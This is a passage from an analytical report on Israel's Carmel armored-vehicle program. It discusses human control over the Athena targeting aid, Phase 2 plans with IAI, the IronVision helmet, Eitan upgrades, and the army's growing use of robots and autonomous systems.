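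In 2024 Israel went further, arguing in a written submission to the UN that international law does not require "human control" over the use of weapons. It said human control was "not an end in and of itself," though it could help an army follow the law. Neither statement mentions Carmel or sets a rule for who must approve a shot from an armored vehicle, and the public accounts of the program don't cite such a rule.

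The United States has at least published a general rule, Directive 3000.09, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The rule doesn't require approval for every shot either, but outsiders can judge a design against it.

In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, examined three Israeli attack drones. Their makers all promised that an operator would authorize the attack and could call it off, but didn't specify how involved the operator had to be. Mako concluded that this approach can work at a manageable pace, but that the drones have few built-in technical safeguards for when decisions are rushed or jamming disrupts the link to the operator. Carmel's crew sits inside the vehicle,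 so jamming can't cut them off from their own weapons. They would still have to rush some decisions, and probably many when fighting in a city.

Responsibility for military AI was scattered while IAI was developing Athena. As of May 2023, no single Israeli body oversaw the field, according to *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023). The ministry set up an AI and Autonomy Administration in January 2025 (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, 2025). The administration belongs to MAFAT, which also runs Carmel. Its job is to develop these systems, not to inspect them independently.

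The public accounts of Carmel also give no error rate for Athena and no test results for its target recognition. Even a very good system could produce mostly false alarms, because most windows in a town have no fighter behind them. Suppose Athena scans 1,000 windows, five of which hide a fighter. If it detects 90 percent of the fighters and falsely marks 1 percent of the other windows, it will mark four or five fighters and about ten windows without one. Roughly two out of three marks would be wrong, and the crew would have to reject them one by one. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, about one mark would be wrong, and approving Athena's suggestions would be much safer.

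## The second phase and what reached the army

In October 2021 the ministry chose IAI over Elbit and Rafael as prime contractor for Carmel's second phase. Israel Hayom described a two-year selection process, so the ministry had probably been comparing the companies since the 2019 trials. The ministry didn't explain why it chose IAI in its announcement in Israel National News. IAI credited a "successful live demonstration," but all three companies had passed the trials. IAI probably had an advantage because its Elta division already built radars, ground robots and defenses against drones.

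That experience mattered because the aim had changed. In Phase 1, the ministry tested whether two people could operate one vehicle. In Phase 2, it wanted the vehicle to lead a group of drones and ground robots, which IAI called a "multidimensional combat team." Amir Geva, who ran IAI's North American business, described Carmel as a new sort of operating system for vehicles, not a vehicle itself (Wasserbly 2021, *AUSA 2021*).

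Leading a team is harder for the software. IAI intended the system to work out a route for every vehicle in the team and choose among all the team's weapons. If a drone spots a missile crew that only one of the robots can hit, the software has to convert the drone's sighting into a position the robot can use, pick the robot's gun over the crewed vehicle's missile, and check that no friendly vehicle is in the way. Cables connect the sensors to the weapons inside a single vehicle, but a team depends on radio, and jamming could leave the crew with an old position for the target or a robot that doesn't respond.

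According to Shephard Media, IAI first had to present its technology on an older tracked vehicle by mid-2022, and various army units would then comment on it during field tests. The ministry planned to put the technology in the Eitan for a pilot stage.

A member of the ministry's Carmel team said at the November 2022 conference on armored vehicles that the ministry and IAI would test whole formations, in which a few crewed vehicles worked with swarms of uncrewed ones. They hoped to show what the speaker called a "much smaller, much leaner force based on only two manned vehicles." With fewer soldiers in danger, a commander would be less likely to have to compromise a mission because of casualties.

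### Four stations for a crew of two

Butterworth reported that the Phase 2 Eitan was to have one panoramic screen at the front and four operator stations, each with its own 24-inch screen. This is an odd layout for a program that set out to cut the crew from four to two. A year earlier, IAI had described the Phase 2 vehicle as having two crew members.

Butterworth's report doesn't assign jobs to the four seats, but most likely two people would run the Eitan and two would direct the robots. Carmel's planners had already left room for a third soldier to operate drones, and the Israeli simulator experiments had shown that leading another vehicle interferes with running your own. The extra seats may also have been for engineers, or for testing different ways to divide the work.

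If the first explanation is right, Phase 2 is consistent with the finding that two people can operate a vehicle, but makes that finding less useful. Two Eitans with four operators each would carry eight people, as many as two Merkavas, so any saving in soldiers would have to come from the robots.

The size of that saving depends on how much attention each robot needs. If the eight people in the two Eitans directed six robots, and each robot was as useful as the four-person tank it replaced, they would do the work of 32 people. But if each robot needed one person's full attention, only one person would be left to drive and fight each Eitan. The Phase 2 plan therefore relies on automation even more than Phase 1 did.

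Four people would also cope better than two with chores and casualties. But a missile that penetrates the vehicle endangers four people instead of two. The consoles presumably also take up space where infantry would sit, which matters in a personnel carrier.

### Little news after 2022

Public information about Phase 2 is sparse after the conference. ThePrint's *As IDF unveils robotic combat task force*, an undated Indian article probably from late 2024, reported Geva as saying that the project was still in development and that Phase 1 was complete. Geva was most likely referring to Carmel, though the article also discusses a second IAI project, Standoff-In. In 2022, the ministry's team had already described Phase 1 as complete, so Geva's remarks added little new information.

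ThePrint's article doesn't mention a trial with two crewed vehicles and a group of robots. That trial would be the most important test of the second phase, because it could show whether the smaller force does the work of a larger one.

The war that began in October 2023, less than a year after the conference, may have delayed such a trial, but it also gave IAI another way to test equipment. According to ThePrint, Israel tries its systems in real situations and keeps adjusting them. Combat is a more realistic test than a mock village, but it is hard to learn from systematically. No ordinary platoon repeats the same mission for comparison, and the manufacturer has an incentive to talk about the missions that worked.

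### The helmet in the Merkava Barak

The best-documented link between Carmel and a vehicle in production is Elbit's IronVision helmet. In 2019 a ministry spokesperson told The Times of Israel that the army would soon use some of the program's technologies, including IronVision in the newest Merkava (*Defense Ministry completes initial tests on updates for IDF armored vehicles*). That tank, the Merkava Mk 4 Barak, was unveiled in September 2023, according to Lappin and Binnie's *Israel ramps up tank, APC production*.

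Carmel may not deserve the credit for putting the IronVision helmet display in the Barak. The ministry had already picked IronVision for the Barak when Elbit installed it in its Carmel demonstrator, and Elbit had also fitted it to an American Stryker by 2018. The trials may have improved the helmet or increased the army's confidence in it, but the Barak would probably have received it without them. The choice of contractor for Phase 2 also had little to do with the helmet reaching the army, since Elbit lost that competition.

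The helmet's service record is even less well documented. During the war in Gaza, Shephard Media's *Israel turns to advanced situational awareness systems* was still citing ministry sources on what the new Merkava would have. It describes IronVision as a helmet for the commander, whereas both soldiers in Elbit's Carmel demonstrator had identical equipment. These accounts don't establish how many Baraks have the helmet, or whether commanders who wear it keep their hatches shut under fire. The second point matters most, because such displays were developed so that crews could keep the hatch shut.

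The Barak also has a computer that resembles Carmel's. Army Technology's *Israel build dozens of Merkava tanks, Namer and Eitan APCs* calls it the first smart mission computer in an Israeli tank, meant to reduce the crew's workload and help them find and hit targets more accurately. (The article also places the Barak in Gaza in 2018, five years before its unveiling, which is probably a mistake.) Its purpose is similar to Athena's, but the article doesn't say the computer came from Carmel. The Barak still has a crew of four, so it did not adopt the program's main idea of a two-person crew.

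### Plans for the Eitan and the Namer

For the other two vehicles, there is evidence only of plans. The ministry said in 2019 that it would gradually install Carmel's technology in the Merkava, Namer and Eitan, and in 2021 it named the Eitan for the pilot stage. The first Eitans from the production line reached the Nahal infantry brigade in May 2023, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Delivery of First Eitan Armored Personnel Carriers* (2023). The Phase 2 plan predated the army's first production Eitans by half a year, and the ministry may have found it hard to spare vehicles for experiments once the war began.

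Globes' *IDF unveils Eitan APC protected by Iron Fist* (September 2026) reported on a newer version of the Eitan with Elbit's Iron Fist active protection system. The addition isn't evidence of Carmel's influence, because Israel had active protection on its tanks years before Carmel began.

Brig. Gen. Shai Amiel, the head of MANTAK, gave a more promising sign on 2 December 2026, when he told the DefenseTech Week conference in Tel Aviv that the Eitan would get a significant upgrade "very soon" and fight alongside robots and autonomous systems. The Jerusalem Post published his remarks with a simulation video of the upgraded vehicle.

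This sounds a lot like Phase 2, with the same vehicle in the same role. The upgrade is the most likely way for Carmel's technology to reach the army, especially since the ministry said in 2021 that the pilot would use the Eitan. But the Jerusalem Post's report of the speech doesn't name Carmel, and neither does Onalert's *Το Ισραήλ σχεδιάζει νέο άρμα μάχης και αναβαθμίζει τα ΤΟΜΠ Eitan* (2026) or NEWSru.co.il's *Минобороны приступило к разработке танка нового поколения* (2026). They also don't name the robots' supplier or give the number of operators. MANTAK could be using IAI's work from Phase 2 or connecting the Eitan to robots the army bought separately during the war.

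Of the three vehicles, the Namer has the weakest evidence of receiving Carmel technology. The 2019 plan included it, but later announcements about Carmel focus on the Eitan.

### What the war showed, and what the ministry bought

The fighting in Gaza supported the planners' case for Carmel. Shephard Media reported that tank commanders sometimes got too little support from their existing systems, especially in cities. Sources in MAFAT said that Israeli tanks had also proved more vulnerable to advanced anti-tank weapons there. MAFAT runs Carmel and had an interest in drawing this conclusion, but it is believable because the planners had worried about missile teams in city streets since before the trials, and admitting that Israeli tanks were vulnerable reflects badly on the ministry that builds them.

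Shephard described a more modest remedy than Carmel, in which the ministry sped up work on loitering weapons for the new Merkava and the Eitan. These are drones with warheads that can circle over an area while their cameras search for a target, then dive onto it. The drone would first send the commander information from behind the next building and could then attack what it had found. Rafael's Carmel entry included such a drone, but the army can add one to a tank without reducing its crew.

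The ministry's spending decisions show that it most urgently wanted more Merkava Baraks, Namers and Eitans, including Eitans with a 30 mm cannon in a turret. In August 2025 it presented a five-year plan worth about $1.5 billion to build them. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Procurement Committee Approves Approximately $1.5B Plan* (2025) gave the number of additional vehicles only as "dozens" and attributed the decision to the vehicles' success in combat. The fleet had driven more than a million kilometers since the war began.

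Shortages probably mattered as much as success, because an army short of tanks will order the tank it already knows how to build. Walla's *יצור הטנקים והנמרים בצה"ל יורחב לראשונה לתעשיות הביטחוניות* reported that three years of fighting had exposed a severe lack of armored vehicles and spare parts, and that the defense establishment was moving some production to private companies.

Carmel's technology could still reach the army under the production plan. By 2019 the ministry was planning to put it into existing vehicles, so each new Barak or Eitan could carry it. The ministry's director general, Amir Baram, also said that work on upgrades and the next generation of vehicles was continuing. But the new Merkavas will need crews of four, and the army will probably use them for decades, so most Israeli tank crews won't shrink soon even if Carmel succeeds completely.

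### Robots without a proven link to Carmel

Israel has also adopted many robots since 2023. The closest connection to Carmel is what the army called the world's first robotic combat task force, which it deployed in Lebanon. ThePrint lists the same kinds of robotic missions that Geva described in October 2024, in battalion-level or even brigade-level operations. IAI developed the technology, and its chief executive, Boaz Levy, mentioned Carmel and Standoff-In as two projects the company had won from the defense establishment.

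Levy's remark shows that one company was doing both kinds of work, and its engineers probably shared software between them. But Levy didn't say that the robots in Lebanon came from Carmel. They could have come from Standoff-In or IAI's older robotics business. Their jobs also differed from those in the Phase 2 plan, because a robot that clears a path for troops is useful without two Eitans to command it.

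Israel's other autonomous systems have an even weaker connection to Carmel. Yaron Sarig, who heads MAFAT's AI and Autonomy Administration, announced in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025) that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems. The total includes drone swarms and ground robots, but Sarig didn't give separate figures for each or mention Carmel. His administration was created in January 2025, so it can't have started Carmel, though it may now influence the program from within the same directorate.

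The army is making similar changes to its own organization. CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* reported that the chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, planned to open a branch for unmanned systems and AI by early December 2026. It will oversee land, sea and air robots that may work alone or with crewed teams. The army's Hoshen plan for 2026 to 2030 has the same priorities. Egozi's *Hoshen Plan 2026-2030* reported that the army wanted robots to lead the way in many missions within 10 to 15 years.

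Carmel's planners had this idea early. MAFAT's Rotem told JNS in 2019 that each Carmel vehicle would operate "in parallel with unmanned ground vehicles and drones," and that the General Staff had discussed uncrewed tanks for the coming decades. The program may have helped make the idea familiar inside the army. But the army would probably have arrived at similar plans without Carmel, because cheap drones transformed the war in Ukraine and Israel's own war gave it many reasons to send a robot first.

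### Interest from other countries

Israel promoted Carmel abroad from the start, and a US Army delegation attended the 2019 showing. After the ministry chose IAI, the company looked for an American partner to compete for a similar US Army program. Geva later told ThePrint that IAI was open to working with India and that the technology would fit any vehicle.

This is a sensible way to sell it, since an army can keep its own vehicles and buy only the electronics and software. Elta's chief executive, Yoav Turgeman, compared the situation to IAI's first drones, which air forces found hard to accept before drones became standard. But the people making these statements have something to sell, and none of them names a customer for Carmel. Foreign officers who attend a demonstration may be considering a purchase, or they may only want to know what Israel is doing.

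### A new tank after all

In his December 2026 speech, General Amiel also announced that MANTAK had begun to redesign Israel's future tank from the chassis up, for the first time in 30 years. The effort is called "Back to the Platform," according to Onalert, and will draw on civilian technology and start-ups. The headline of Maariv's *משרד הביטחון מציג* called the tank the replacement for the Merkava 4.

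The ministry's spokesperson told The Times of Israel in 2019 that Carmel began as an attempt to create a new tank, then shifted toward equipment for existing vehicles while keeping open the possibility of a new one. An early forecast in The Algemeiner was that a Carmel vehicle would enter service in about 2025 or even 2027. But according to Amiel's announcement, Israel is at the beginning of a design, and reports of the speech don't give a completion date.

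They don't link the new tank to Carmel either. But a new chassis would suit Carmel's ideas better than any upgrade, because a smaller crew saves weight only if engineers design a smaller hull around it from the start. The number of seats in the new tank should therefore be a good indication of how far the army trusts the two-person crew, but Amiel has not announced that number.
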